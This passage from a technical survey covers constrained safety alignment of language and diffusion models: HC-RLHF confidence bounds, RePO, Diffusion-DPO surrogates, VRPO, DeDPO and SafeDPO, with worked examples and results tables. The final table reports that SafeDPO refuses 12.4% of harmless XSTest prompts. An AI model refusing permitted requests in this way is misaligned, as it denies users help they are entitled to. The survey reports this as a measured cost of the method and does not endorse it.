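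Near the solution, each step multiplies the distance to it by about √(1 − 0.05η + 0.21η²). The −0.05η term comes from the KL penalty and reduces the distance, while the 0.21η² term comes from the circling and increases it. At η = 0.6 the distance grows by about 2% per step, but at any η below about 0.24 it shrinks. Because the two-number problem has no KL penalty, it makes plain updates look worse than they are in regularised alignment. The optimistic method's advantage is that it tolerates larger steps.

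Their language-model test fits this explanation. When they trained Alpaca-7B with deliberately large step sizes, the optimistic method produced a safer model with a higher reward than the plain method did. They used a simplified version in which only the multiplier update was optimistic and the model was updated with ordinary PPO. The test shows that extrapolating the multiplier's gradient helps when steps are too large, but it doesn't measure how much this would help in a well-tuned run.

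An easier safeguard is to save the model from every round and return the best one that meets the limit, as C-DPO does. However, the more models a developer compares on the same prompts, the more likely one of them is to pass by luck.

### A measured average is only an estimate

To guard against lucky results, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, keep some prompts out of training and use them for a single final test. Their method, HC-RLHF, samples an answer to each of these n prompts, scores its cost and computes an upper confidence bound:

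$$U = \bar c + t_{1-\delta,\,n-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n}.$$

Here c̄ is the average cost, s is the standard deviation, and t is the quantile of Student's t distribution for the chosen error rate δ. The algorithm returns the model only if U is at or below the threshold. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution, and the developer may keep the old model. The probability of returning a model whose true average cost exceeds the threshold is then at most δ.

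The spread of the costs strongly affects the outcome. With 2,000 independent answers, C-DPO's model at λ = 0.4 would narrowly fail to meet a limit of 0, because its 95% upper bound would be 0.03. It would need about 2,250 answers to pass.

A model trained to land exactly on the limit will usually fail such a test, so HC-RLHF trains against a stricter constraint:

$$\bar c + K s \le b, \qquad K = 4\,\frac{t_{1-\delta,\,B-1}}{\sqrt B} + 2\,\frac{t_{1-\delta,\,n-1}}{\sqrt n}.$$

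B is the number of answers in a training batch. Chittepu and colleagues chose the factors 4 and 2 by experiment, to allow for the many models that training produces. With δ = 0.1, a batch of 128 and 4,000 test prompts, K is about 0.5, so the average must be about half a standard deviation below the limit. Most of this margin comes from the small batch. A Lagrange multiplier enforces the constraint during reinforcement learning as usual.

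The guarantee covers sampling error in the average cost, but not errors in the cost model. If the cost model scores a harmful answer as safe, adding test prompts will make the estimated average more precise but won't correct that error. Chittepu and colleagues also train their cost model on comparisons alone, without the safe/unsafe labels that set the zero point in Safe RLHF, so a certified average below 0 does not by itself mean the answers are acceptable.

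The theorem also assumes that the sample average is normally distributed, which is reasonable for large samples. Hoeffding's inequality can replace this assumption if the costs are bounded. Users' prompts must also resemble the test prompts, and Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee weakens if users learn to rephrase harmful requests.

They tested the guarantee by training a model with 1.5 billion parameters 30 times, on resampled sets of 1,000 prompts, with δ = 0.1 and a threshold of 0. None of the 30 models violated the constraint on a large held-out set. If the runs were independent, this would put the failure rate below 9.5% with 95% confidence, just within the 10% that δ allows. But every candidate also passed the final test, so the experiment is evidence that the cautious training produces safe models, but little evidence that the test would catch an unsafe one.

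A second experiment compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF at five thresholds, using Llama-3.2-3B, 72,000 training prompts and 4,000 test prompts. Both methods met thresholds of 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF met −9 and −12. The experiment used one run per threshold. When GPT-4 compared the two methods' answers to 100 prompts, HC-RLHF won 55 comparisons and lost 30 on helpfulness, and won 46 and lost 29 on harmlessness.

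### A safe average can hide unsafe answers

Even when the average cost is measured perfectly, very safe answers can offset harmful ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this safety compensation in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, a model's answer to one prompt has a cost of −10 and its answer to another has a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, so the model satisfies a limit of 0 although the second answer is unsafe.

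They propose to require every answer to have a cost of at most 0. This is equivalent to requiring the average of max(c, 0) to be zero, because safe answers then contribute nothing and cannot offset unsafe ones. Their method, rectified policy optimisation (RePO), maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) - \lambda\max(c(x,y),0)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The cost model classifies the answers in each batch as safe or unsafe. The update for a safe answer uses only its reward, while the update for an unsafe one also penalises its cost, with weight λ. This weight rises with the average of max(c, 0) up to a fixed ceiling, and it never falls because that average is never negative. For the same reason, no model can satisfy the constraint strictly, so the usual condition for strong duality fails. Peng and colleagues therefore treat λ as a growing penalty rather than a Lagrange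 multiplier.

In the running example, A has a probability of 50% under the average limit. The rectified penalty lowers this to 1.3% at λ = 5 and to less than one in a million at λ = 15, but never to zero.

The stricter rule also depends more on the cost model. Under an average limit, a harmless answer that the cost model scores slightly above zero has little effect. RePO penalises every such answer, and safe answers can't offset the error. SafeDPO aims for a similar hard constraint by changing the preference pairs.

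Peng and colleagues compared RePO with published versions of Safe RLHF and SACPO based on Alpaca-7B. The Safe RLHF model's answers to PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts had an average cost of −12.50, far below 0, yet the cost model still marked 9.4% of them as unsafe. The RePO model had 3.9% unsafe answers, an average cost of −13.85 and a higher reward. On Llama-3.2-3B, Safe RLHF had an average cost of −6.92 and 23.3% unsafe answers, while RePO had an average cost of −12.43 and 8.5% unsafe answers.

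The RePO paper treats the comparison with Safe RLHF as a test of the rectified penalty alone. On Llama-3.2-3B, however, RePO's learning rate for the language model was 2.5 times that of Safe RLHF, and its much lower average cost suggests that it was pushed harder towards safety in general. A Safe RLHF model with a stricter threshold might have closed part of the gap.

The training curves are better evidence. On a set of prompts where Alpaca-7B already met the average limit, nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Over five runs, Safe RLHF did little to reduce that number because its constraint was already satisfied. RePO kept reducing it until only a few answers in each batch of 128 were unsafe.

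### What to measure before claiming that a constraint holds

To check whether a model satisfies the constraint, the developer should test the version that users will get, with the same sampling settings. The test prompts should not have been used to train the model, choose λ or pick among saved models. The developer can then compute an upper confidence bound on the average cost and compare it with the threshold. If several answers share a prompt, the developer should average their costs first, because answers to the same prompt are not independent.

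The average should come with a measure of spread, such as the share of answers above the limit and the average of max(c, 0). A developer who wants harmful answers to be rare also needs an upper bound on that share. For example, if the model gives no unsafe answers to 300 independent prompts, its rate of unsafe answers is below 1% with 95% confidence.

Results by category can differ greatly from the overall figure. Peng and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge the Alpaca-7B models on five sets of prompts. The table gives the percentage of answers GPT-4o rated safe.

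| Prompt set | Number of prompts | Starting model | Safe RLHF | SACPO | RePO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 100 | 48.0 | 81.0 | 69.0 | 94.0 |
| Physical safety | 100 | 16.0 | 22.0 | 33.0 | 49.0 |
| Hateful speech | 178 | 19.8 | 42.7 | 63.5 | 66.7 |
| Controversial topics | 40 | 20.0 | 50.0 | 80.5 | 67.5 |
| Malicious instructions | 100 | 15.5 | 66.3 | 61.2 | 84.7 |

RePO does well on prompts like those it was trained on, but about half of its answers on physical safety are unsafe. Its overall rate of unsafe answers therefore depends on what users ask. If 10% of prompts concerned physical safety and the rest resembled PKU-SafeRLHF, about 10.5% of answers would be unsafe. With an equal split, the figure would be 28.5%.

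Checking the constraint in small categories takes more prompts than checking an overall average. With 40 controversial prompts, RePO's rate of 67.5% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. Checking many categories also makes it more likely that the model passes at least one by luck, so each category needs a stricter test. With five categories, limiting the chance of a false pass to 1% in each keeps the chance of any false pass to at most 5%.

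All these figures depend on the scorer, so people should also label a random sample of answers, including some that the cost model classifies as safe. One cost model that Peng and colleagues trained on PKU-SafeRLHF correctly classified 86% of test responses as safe or unsafe. Its 14% error rate is too high to show on its own that fewer than 5% of a model's answers are harmful.

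## Which steps fail when the model is a diffusion model?

All the constrained methods described so far train language models. With a diffusion model, DPO needs a substitute for the log ratios in its loss. Wallace and colleagues derived the standard substitute in 2023 and called the method Diffusion-DPO. According to *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (Liu, Shao and colleagues, 2024), the developers of the image generator Stable Diffusion 3 applied it to their large base models.

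With this substitute, constrained alignment steps that only score finished images still work. Steps that compare likelihoods become noisy, and one of them, importance weighting, fails.

### The likelihood of an image is an integral over paths

Many sequences of intermediate images, or paths, can end in the same finished image, and its likelihood adds up the probability of all of them:

$$\pi_\theta(y_0\mid x) = \int p(y_T)\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi_\theta(y_{t-1}\mid y_t,x)\;dy_1\cdots dy_T.$$

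Here y_T is the pure noise that the sampler starts from, y₀ is the finished image, and T is the number of denoising steps.

Suppose a sampler had a single intermediate step with only two possible images, each with probability 0.5. If the finished image follows the first with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.02, its likelihood is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.11. A real sampler works with thousands of continuous pixel values over as many as a thousand steps, so there are too many paths to add up this way. Running the sampler many times helps little in estimating the likelihood, because almost every run ends at a different image.

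A deterministic sampler has only one path to each image, so an exact formula can give the image's likelihood by tracking how much the sampler stretches or compresses the space around that path. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a book-length introduction, warns that this computation is intensive and that gradients through the whole path can vanish or explode. DPO would need the calculation for both images in every pair.

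### From paths to denoising errors

Diffusion-DPO avoids the integral by applying DPO to whole paths instead of finished images. The derivation begins by giving each path a reward R. The reward of an image is then the average over the paths that could have produced it:

$$r(x,y_0) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta(y_{1:T}\mid y_0,x)}\big[R(x,y_{0:T})\big].$$

This step loses nothing if R depends only on the finished image, because R and r are then equal.

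The KL penalty also moves to paths, so the objective becomes

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y_{0:T})\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y_{0:T}\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{0:T}\mid x)\big).$$

The KL divergence between paths is never smaller than the KL divergence between finished images, so for any model the new objective is a lower bound on the old one. The solution to the new objective is the reference model's path distribution reweighted by exp(R/β). If R depends only on the finished image, the finished images follow the same tilted distribution as before.

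Solving for the reward, as DPO does, gives the log ratio of two path probabilities. Both models start from the same noise, so the log ratio is a sum with one term for each denoising step:

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{0:T}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{0:T}\mid x)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{t-1}\mid y_t,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{t-1}\mid y_t,x)}.$$

Each term is easy to compute for a known path, but the dataset contains only finished images. An image's reward is an average over the paths by which the current model could have reached it, and these are generally impractical to sample. Diffusion-DPO instead uses paths made by adding noise to the finished image (forward noising), as in ordinary diffusion training. This approximation can err in either direction, so it does not give a bound.

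Forward noising makes each term simple. Both models' denoising steps are Gaussian with the same variance, so the average log ratio depends only on squared distances between their means. The means differ only through the predicted noise, as Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, spell out. Write d for the trained model's denoising error minus the reference model's:

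$$d_\theta(y_t) = \big\|\varepsilon-\varepsilon_\theta(y_t,t,x)\big\|^2 - \big\|\varepsilon-\varepsilon_{\text{ref}}(y_t,t,x)\big\|^2.$$

The surrogate for the log ratio is then

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_0\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_0\mid x)} \;\approx\; -\,T\,\mathbb{E}_{t,\varepsilon}\big[\omega_t\,d_\theta(y_t)\big],$$

where ω_t is a positive weight that depends on the noise level. If the trained model denoises an image better than the reference does, the surrogate treats the image as having become more likely.

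The average over noise levels and noise draws still sits inside the logistic function. Because −log σ is convex, Jensen's inequality implies that moving the average outside can only raise the loss. Training can then use one random noise level for each pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Diff-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(-\beta T\omega_t\big[d_\theta(y^w_t)-d_\theta(y^l_t)\big]\Big)\Big].$$

This is an upper bound on the loss with forward noising, but not on the exact DPO loss. Implementations also usually give every noise level the same weight instead of the derived ω_t, as Kim, Lyu and colleagues (2025) note in *Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision*.

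Suppose the reference model has a denoising error of 0.12 on both images, and the trained model has 0.09 on the winner and 0.14 on the loser. The values of d are −0.03 and 0.02, so the bracket is −0.05. If βTω_t is 40, the input to the logistic function is 2 and the loss is 0.127, compared with 0.693 before training. The loss depends only on the difference between the two values of d, so it can also fall while the winner's error rises. The next section discusses this problem.

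*The Principles of Diffusion Models* simplifies further by dropping the logistic function from its final formula. The resulting loss has no lower limit, since training can keep increasing the loser's error. The logistic function keeps this from dominating training by giving little weight to pairs the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin.

### What forward noising gets wrong

The error from forward noising has an exact expression. Write q for the forward noising process and define a gap for each model:

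$$G_\theta(y_0) = \mathrm{KL}\big(q(y_{1:T}\mid y_0)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(y_{1:T}\mid y_0,x)\big).$$

The gap measures how far the noised paths are from the paths by which the model would actually have reached the image. Splitting each path probability into the likelihood of the image and the probability of the path given the image leads to

$$\mathbb{E}_q\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{0:T}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{0:T}\mid x)}\right] = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_0\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_0\mid x)} - \big(G_\theta-G_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

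Equal gaps cancel, so the surrogate can be accurate even when both gaps are large. But if training raises an image's log-likelihood by 2 while widening its gap from 1 to 2.5, the surrogate rises by only 0.5.

Ordinary diffusion training limits the gap because, with the right weights, its loss is the negative log-likelihood plus the gap. Diffusion-DPO is not guaranteed to limit it, because it trains the model to be worse at denoising losers. That can lower their likelihood or widen the gap, and the loss doesn't distinguish between the two.

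Several papers treat forward noising as the main weakness of Diffusion-DPO. Kim and colleagues object that the training targets come from finished images and do not reflect the path the model follows during generation. *Inversion-DPO* (2025) similarly criticizes large estimation errors, and runs a deterministic sampler in reverse to recover the path that leads to each image. This removes the need for random noising if the inversion is accurate.

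*Offline Preference Optimization for Rectified Flow with Noise-Tracked Pairs* (2026) takes a simpler approach for flow models that move along nearly straight lines. It records the noise from which each image was generated and places the intermediate images on the line between that noise and the final image. Knowing the starting noise removes one source of mismatch, leaving only the error along the line. The method needs this noise, so it does not directly apply to photographs or to older datasets that kept only the images.

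Wang and colleagues show in a small experiment that samples can move away from realistic data as the surrogate loss falls. They trained a diffusion model on points on a circle embedded in 32 dimensions, then used Diffusion-DPO to favour the right half. The samples moved to the right, but many left the circle. Wang and colleagues attribute this to measuring errors equally in all directions, including those that lead away from realistic data. The experiment does not separate this cause from the error of forward noising, or from DPO's general tendency to lower the probability of rejected samples without specifying where that probability should go.

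### Noise inside the logistic function

Even a surrogate that is right on average can lead to the wrong model, because the loss is not linear in it. In the running example, annotators prefer answer A to answer B 73% of the time, so the correct score difference is 1. With an exact score of 1, the loss for a pair in which A wins is 0.313. If a random draw instead gives a score of 3 or −1 with equal probability, the average score is still 1, but the losses are 0.049 and 1.313. Their average is 0.681, more than double the loss with the exact score.

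Averaging several draws before applying the logistic function reduces this bias, which is the gap in Jensen's inequality. With four draws, the average loss falls to 0.408, so the bias drops from 0.368 to 0.094. Diffusion-DPO uses a single draw, so its loss has the full bias.

A constant bias would not matter for training, but this one changes with the score and so moves the optimum. The direction depends on how the noise behaves:

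- If the noise stays at ±2 whatever the model does, the best fit to the 73% preference is a score of 1.93. The model moves almost twice as far from the reference as it should.
- If the noise grows in proportion to the score, so that a draw gives either 3 times the score or −1 times the score, the best fit is 0.19. The model hardly moves.

Fixed noise arises when the trained and reference models are evaluated on different noise draws. The standard Diffusion-DPO loss uses the same draw for both models, so the noise vanishes when the models are identical and grows as they become more different. The loss should therefore behave more like the proportional case, with a bias towards moving too little.

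This suggests another explanation for the results of Kim and colleagues, who train one copy of the model on winners and another on losers, then use the copies' predictions as targets in place of the random noise. In their experiments, this improves both text-image alignment and aesthetic quality over forward-noising targets. However, their method still creates the noisy images by forward noising. A perfectly trained copy would predict the average of all the noise draws that could have produced a noisy image, so using its prediction leaves the average score unchanged and only makes the score less noisy. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a less noisy surrogate instead of a more faithful path.

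### Measured noise in a diffusion language model

The best measurements of this noise come from text. LLaDA is an 8-billion-parameter diffusion language model that starts from a fully masked answer and gradually fills in the words. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) aligned it with DPO in *LLaDA 1.5*, using a lower bound on the log-likelihood as the surrogate. They estimated the bound by masking random parts of an answer and measuring how well the model predicted the missing words. The DPO score combines four such estimates, for the winner and the loser under both the trained model and the reference.

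Zhu and colleagues prove that the bias of the loss is at most the average standard deviation of this estimated score, ŝ, and that the extra variance per pair is at most four times the average variance of ŝ. The bias bound is loose. In the example above, the standard deviation is 2 and the actual bias is 0.37. But the bound also applies to image models, because the proof requires only that the estimates are unbiased and that the slope of log σ never exceeds 1.

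Their method, variance-reduced preference optimisation (VRPO), lowers the variance by averaging more draws, using a different masking level for each draw, and giving the trained and reference models the same masked text. Zhu and colleagues call the last technique antithetic sampling, although statisticians usually call it common random numbers. The table shows how these choices affect the variance and scores on three benchmarks: GSM8K (school mathematics), HumanEval (programming), and Arena-Hard (open-ended requests).

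| Draws per estimate | Same masks for both models | Variance of score | GSM8K | HumanEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | – | 78.6 | 49.4 | 10.0 |
| 1 | yes | 44.0 | 80.1 | 50.6 | 13.5 |
| 4, all at one masking level | yes | 7.3 | 81.4 | 48.2 | 13.8 |
| 4, at different levels | yes | 2.2 | 82.8 | 51.2 | 13.9 |
| 8, at different levels | yes | 1.0 | 83.3 | 52.4 | 14.3 |
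| 4, at different levels | no | 2183.7 | 82.0 | 47.0 | 15.6 |

More draws improve all three benchmarks. In the last row, giving the two models different masks raises the variance about a thousandfold, yet GSM8K falls by only 0.8 points and Arena-Hard rises by 1.7. Zhu and colleagues suggest that seeing more varied masks may help the model in other ways. The benchmark scores also have sampling error. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the drop from 51.2 to 47.0 is a difference of about seven problems.

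Training the final model, LLaDA 1.5, used eight draws and 350,000 preference pairs. Eight draws take about eight times as much computation as one, but the alignment stage still took less than 0.5% of the computation used for pre-training. LLaDA 1.5 scored 0.1 to 4.7 points higher than the starting model on all nine benchmarks.

These results concern the noise in the surrogate, not its gap from the true likelihood. Zhu and colleagues, citing earlier work, treat that gap as negligible for a well-trained model, and they did not measure the bias of the loss because it is difficult to estimate. It is an open question whether the gap stays negligible after DPO lowers the likelihood of rejected samples. This matters more for constrained methods than for benchmark scores, because a model can become more useful even if it moves the wrong distance from the reference, but that distance affects whether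 it meets a cost limit.

### Which parts of the constrained methods carry over

No paper seems to compare the constrained methods on this point, so we derived the table by substituting the surrogate into each method and checking which quantities the method needs.

| Part of the method | What it needs | With a diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| Relabelling pairs by r − λc (C-DPO) | Scores of finished outputs | Unchanged |
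| Measuring the trained model's cost (C-DPO, CAID) | New samples and a cost model | Works, but each sample takes many network evaluations |
| Finding λ before training (MoCAN) | Scored samples from the reference model | Works, but training may miss the target |
| Log ratios in place of scores (PeCAN) | Accurate likelihood ratios | Only noisy estimates are available |
| Dividing by λ inside the loss (PD-DPO, SACPO) | Likelihood ratios inside a logistic function | Computable, but sensitive to errors when λ is small |
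| Squared-error loss (PD-IPO) | Likelihood ratios inside a square | Computable, with a different bias |
| Importance weights (PD-DPO, PD-IPO) | Exponentials of log ratios | Unusable in most cases |

C-DPO and MoCAN need a reward model and a cost model, as *BSO* (2026), a paper on safety alignment for language models, notes. This requirement becomes an advantage with a diffusion model, because both models score the finished image without using its likelihood.

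#### Relabelling and fresh samples

Liu and colleagues relabel each pair according to r − λc, a step that does not depend on the type of generator. For a diffusion model, the new labels then go into the Diffusion-DPO loss instead of the DPO loss.

Updating λ takes more computation for a diffusion model. In each round, C-DPO sampled four answers to each of 1,000 prompts. Generating 4,000 images with 50 denoising steps each takes 200,000 network evaluations. Most image generators also use classifier-free guidance, which combines predictions made with and without the prompt, doubling the total to 400,000. The Diffusion-DPO loss needs four evaluations per pair, so one update of λ takes as many evaluations as computing the loss on 100,000 pairs, not counting the gradients.

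Sampling from a language model is also slow, because the network runs once per token. But a language model can store its earlier computations and process only the newest token, whereas every denoising step processes the entire image. Faster samplers take fewer steps but produce somewhat different images, so the constraint cost should be measured on images made with the same sampler and guidance strength that users will get.

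#### Solving for λ first

MoCAN's search for λ also works for diffusion models, because it needs only scored samples from the reference model, not likelihoods. But classifier-free guidance changes the distribution of images. If the samples use it, λ is right for the guided reference model, while the Diffusion-DPO loss compares the unguided predictions.

Even the right λ does not guarantee the right average cost, because the surrogate affects how far the model moves from the reference model. In the running example at λ = 0.343, suppose noise in the surrogate doubles every gap between the log ratios. The model then gives answer A with probability 0.62 instead of 0.50, and its average cost is 0.24, above the limit of 0. If noise halves the gaps instead, the average cost is −0.16. This second model meets the limit only because the reference model already did. If the reference model were above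 the limit, moving too little would leave the trained model above it as well.

PeCAN uses log ratios in place of scores. For a diffusion model, these ratios would come from the surrogate, and because PeCAN exponentiates them, errors that would be small in a score can change λ considerably.

#### Dividing by λ

Wei and colleagues applied PD-DPO to language models, but its loss also has a diffusion version. Let d^r be the trained model's denoising error minus that of the reward-aligned model, y_s the safer image and y_h the more harmful one. The loss becomes

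$$\mathcal{L}_\lambda = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(-\frac{\beta T\omega_t}{\lambda}\Big[d^{\,r}_\theta(y_{s,t}) - d^{\,r}_\theta(y_{h,t})\Big]\right)\right].$$

The danger is the division by λ. In the running example, the logistic function should receive 2, the difference in cost between A and B, whatever the value of λ. Suppose that separate noise draws leave an error of 0.5 or −0.5 in β times the log-ratio difference. Dividing by λ magnifies this error, and the fitted cost difference grows with it:

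| λ | Error inside the logistic function | Fitted cost difference (correct value: 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±0.5 | 2.09 |
| 0.343 | ±1.46 | 2.71 |
| 0.1 | ±5 | 6.16 |

At λ = 0.1, the trained model moves about three times as far from the reward-aligned model as it should.

Using the same draws for both models removes much of this problem. A smaller λ means a smaller change to the model, and with shared draws the noise shrinks with that change, so the ratio of noise to signal stays about the same. Other errors do not shrink with λ. If random fluctuations in training or a mismatch in the paths shift β times the log-ratio difference by 0.2, the shift is a tenth of the signal at λ = 1 and equal to the signal at λ = 0.1. A diffusion version of PD-DPO would therefore need a higher floor on λ than the language-model version, although in theory that floor should be as low as possible.

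SACPO's second stage uses the same loss, so it has the same weakness. PD-IPO instead fits log-ratio differences with a squared error. If the noise in the estimated differences has constant variance, it adds a constant to the loss without changing the optimum. If the noise grows as the model moves away from the reward-aligned model, it raises the loss more for larger changes, so the model stays too close to the reward-aligned model and is less safe than intended. Using an independent estimate for each factor of the square would remove this bias.

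#### Importance weights

PD-DPO's multiplier update weights each labelled output by a likelihood ratio. A diffusion model gives only an estimate of the logarithm of that ratio, and exponentiating a noisy estimate makes the weight much too large on average. If the estimated log ratio is 2 too high or 2 too low with equal probability, the average weight is 3.8 times too large.

Real errors are probably much larger. The score in the LLaDA experiments is the difference between the winner's and loser's log ratios, multiplied by β, and its variance was 1.0 in the least noisy setting. If β were 0.1 and the winner and loser contributed equally to that variance, each log ratio would have a variance of 50. Gaussian noise with a variance of 50 multiplies the average weight by e²⁵, or about 72 billion. Dividing by the sum of the weights would cancel a factor common to all outputs, but a few weights overestimated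 by chance would still dominate the average.

Without usable weights, updating the multiplier requires new images and a person or model to judge them. PD-DPO then loses the advantage of reusing its cost labels, and a cost model is hard to avoid unless people label new images in every round.

### Biased labels are a separate problem

More draws and better paths improve the surrogate but don't correct wrong labels. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this second source of error. Human comparisons of images are expensive, so developers often use a vision-language model to label most of the pairs. These labels can be wrong in a consistent direction. In one of the paper's examples, labels from Qwen 2.5-VL favour images with a coherent style, while people give more weight to photorealism when the prompt specifies it.

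Their method, DeDPO, computes the loss on all pairs with synthetic labels, then adds a correction from the pairs that people have also labelled. Write z for the human label and ẑ for the synthetic one, where 1 means that the second image wins. The correction is equivalent to training on a new target for each pair that has a human label:

$$\hat z + \frac{n_l+n_u}{n_l}\,(z-\hat z),$$

where n_l is the number of pairs with human labels and n_u is the number without. The expected loss then equals the expected loss with human labels on every pair, however poor the synthetic labels are. This requires the human-labelled pairs to be a random sample and the labelling model to be independent of the training data.

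Suppose people label a quarter of the pairs, so the factor is 4. If the synthetic label is 0.8 and the human label is 0, the new target is 0.8 − 3.2 = −2.4, which is not a probability. The loss for that pair then falls without limit as the model becomes more confident in the human choice. Pham and colleagues avoid this in their convergence theorem by assuming bounded scores. The error in the theorem shrinks as the total number of pairs grows, but the omitted constants depend on the share with human labels, so a very small human sample would still give noisy results.

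In experiments with two datasets and several labelling models, DeDPO beat standard DPO with the same number of human labels. It came close to the performance of fully human-supervised training while using a quarter of the human labels. The gains were largest where the synthetic labels differed most from human labels.

DeDPO gives an unbiased estimate of the Diffusion-DPO loss, so it has the same errors from forward noising and Jensen's inequality. It could still be useful for constrained alignment, where synthetic labels reduce the number of people who have to look at harmful images. Its correction would keep a consistently lenient labelling model from distorting the cost. However, the correction applies to comparisons, and a limit on average cost would also need unbiased labels on single images to set the zero point.

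### Safety training without a learned multiplier

No published method appears to train Diffusion-DPO with a learned multiplier on separate reward and cost pairs. Existing safety methods instead encode the desired behaviour in the preference pairs. *AlignGuard* (2024), for example, trains image generators for safety with the ordinary Diffusion-DPO loss, which has no multiplier.

*Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Lei, Bai et al., 2025) makes the preference label depend on the user. Its dataset contains 44,100 pairs of safe and harmful images for 1,000 simulated users. The safe image is preferred if the user has banned the kind of content the prompt asks for, and the harmful image is preferred if the user allows it. The trained model receives a description of the user along with the prompt. This gives each user a different boundary, but the method does not set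 or check a numerical limit on how often the model crosses it.

*When Physical Preferences Meet Semantic Constraints* (2026) comes closer to the constrained problem. It aims to make generated videos physically plausible while keeping them faithful to their text descriptions, and formulates this as constrained preference optimisation. In about 51.5% of its physical preference pairs, the more plausible video matches the text less well than the rejected one, so ordinary preference training improves the physics and worsens the match. Its constraint uses an automatic score for the match between text and video, whereas PD-DPO would learn the cost from a second set of comparisons.

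## Can the constraint be placed on the preference pairs themselves?

Checking an average cost requires new samples from the trained model, which take a lot of compute to generate with a diffusion model. Constraining how training uses each preference pair avoids this sampling, because the pairs and their labels already exist. However, the developer can no longer set a threshold on the average cost, since a rule about pairs does not determine how often the trained model produces a harmful answer. Most of these methods have no Lagrange multiplier. One has a multiplier for every pair, but the values are calculated with a formula rather than learned.

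### Reordering pairs to ban unsafe answers

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, return to the ban on every unsafe answer that Safe RLHF had relaxed, and write it into the reward:

$$r_c(x,y) = \begin{cases} r(x,y) & \text{if } c(x,y)\le 0,\\ -\infty & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The tilted distribution for this reward gives unsafe answers zero probability and keeps the safe answers in their usual proportions. In the running example, A has probability 0, B has 0.731, and C has 0.269.

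This amounts to a penalty that is infinite from the start. Kim and colleagues also analyse a finite penalty p on every unsafe answer. They prove that unsafe answers have a total probability of at most ε once

$$p \;\ge\; r_{\max}-r_{\min} + \beta\log\frac{1-\delta}{\delta} + \beta\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon},$$

where δ is a lower bound on the probability that the reference model gives to safe answers on any prompt. In the example, a penalty of 5.9 is enough to bring A below 1%. Under an average limit, λ settles at 0.343 because a larger value would waste reward. A complete ban has no such balance to find, so SafeDPO has no multiplier.

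Labels that follow the new reward need no scoring models, only a safe/unsafe label for each answer. There are three cases:

- If both answers are safe, the helpfulness label stands.
- If only one is safe, it becomes the winner, whichever answer the annotators found more helpful.
- If both are unsafe, SafeDPO discards the pair.

Ordinary DPO then runs on the reordered pairs. As with C-DPO's shortcut, the loss has no finite minimum, because the safe answer is preferred in every mixed pair. That suits the goal here, since the unsafe answer's probability should fall to zero. In practice, training stops before that, so unsafe answers keep some probability.

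Kim and colleagues prove that this loss equals the one that labels drawn from the new reward would give. The proof is weak in the third case, where both answers are unsafe. Both rewards are then −∞, so their difference is undefined, and the proof proceeds as if such pairs never occurred. Real datasets contain them, probably on the prompts that the reference model handles worst, and SafeDPO learns nothing from them.

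SafeDPO also has a margin Δ, which it subtracts inside the logistic function on mixed pairs:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta[\rho(y_w)-\rho(y_l)]-\Delta\big).$$

*BSO* objects that the margin is a heuristic that does not follow from the objective. Kim and colleagues prove that the margin leaves the optimum unchanged, because the best gap on a mixed pair is infinite with or without it. But the margin strongly affects where a finite training run ends. When β times the gap reaches 5, the gradient weight on a mixed pair is 0.007 without a margin and 0.993 with a margin of Δ = 10. In the experiments, the share of safe answers stayed high for every Δ from 0 to 20, and Δ = 50 made the model less helpful.

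Kim and colleagues trained a fine-tuned Alpaca-7B model on PKU-SafeRLHF with Δ = 10. The table compares the resulting model with three versions of ordinary DPO. Helpfulness was measured by a scoring model and scaled so that the starting model gets 0 and DPO trained on helpfulness labels gets 10. The last two columns come from XSTest, a benchmark with 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, plus 200 harmful prompts.

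| Method | Helpfulness | Safe answers, PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmless prompts refused, XSTest | Safe answers to harmful prompts, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness | 10.0 | 38.6% | 0% | 14.5% |
| DPO on helpfulness, unsafe winners removed | 9.0 | 50.5% | 0.4% | 26.5% |
| DPO on harmlessness | 1.0 | 76.8% | 4.0% | 81.5% |
| SafeDPO | 4.9 | 97.2% | 12.4% | 100% |

The second row helps explain the result. Removing pairs with unsafe winners leaves exactly the pairs that SafeDPO keeps unchanged, without the ones it swaps. When Kim and colleagues gave this filtered version the same margin of 10, its share of safe answers rose to 62.1%, still far below SafeDPO's 97.2%. The difference comes from the swapped pairs, in which the harmful answer was more helpful than the safe one. These are the cases where a model most needs to learn to refuse.

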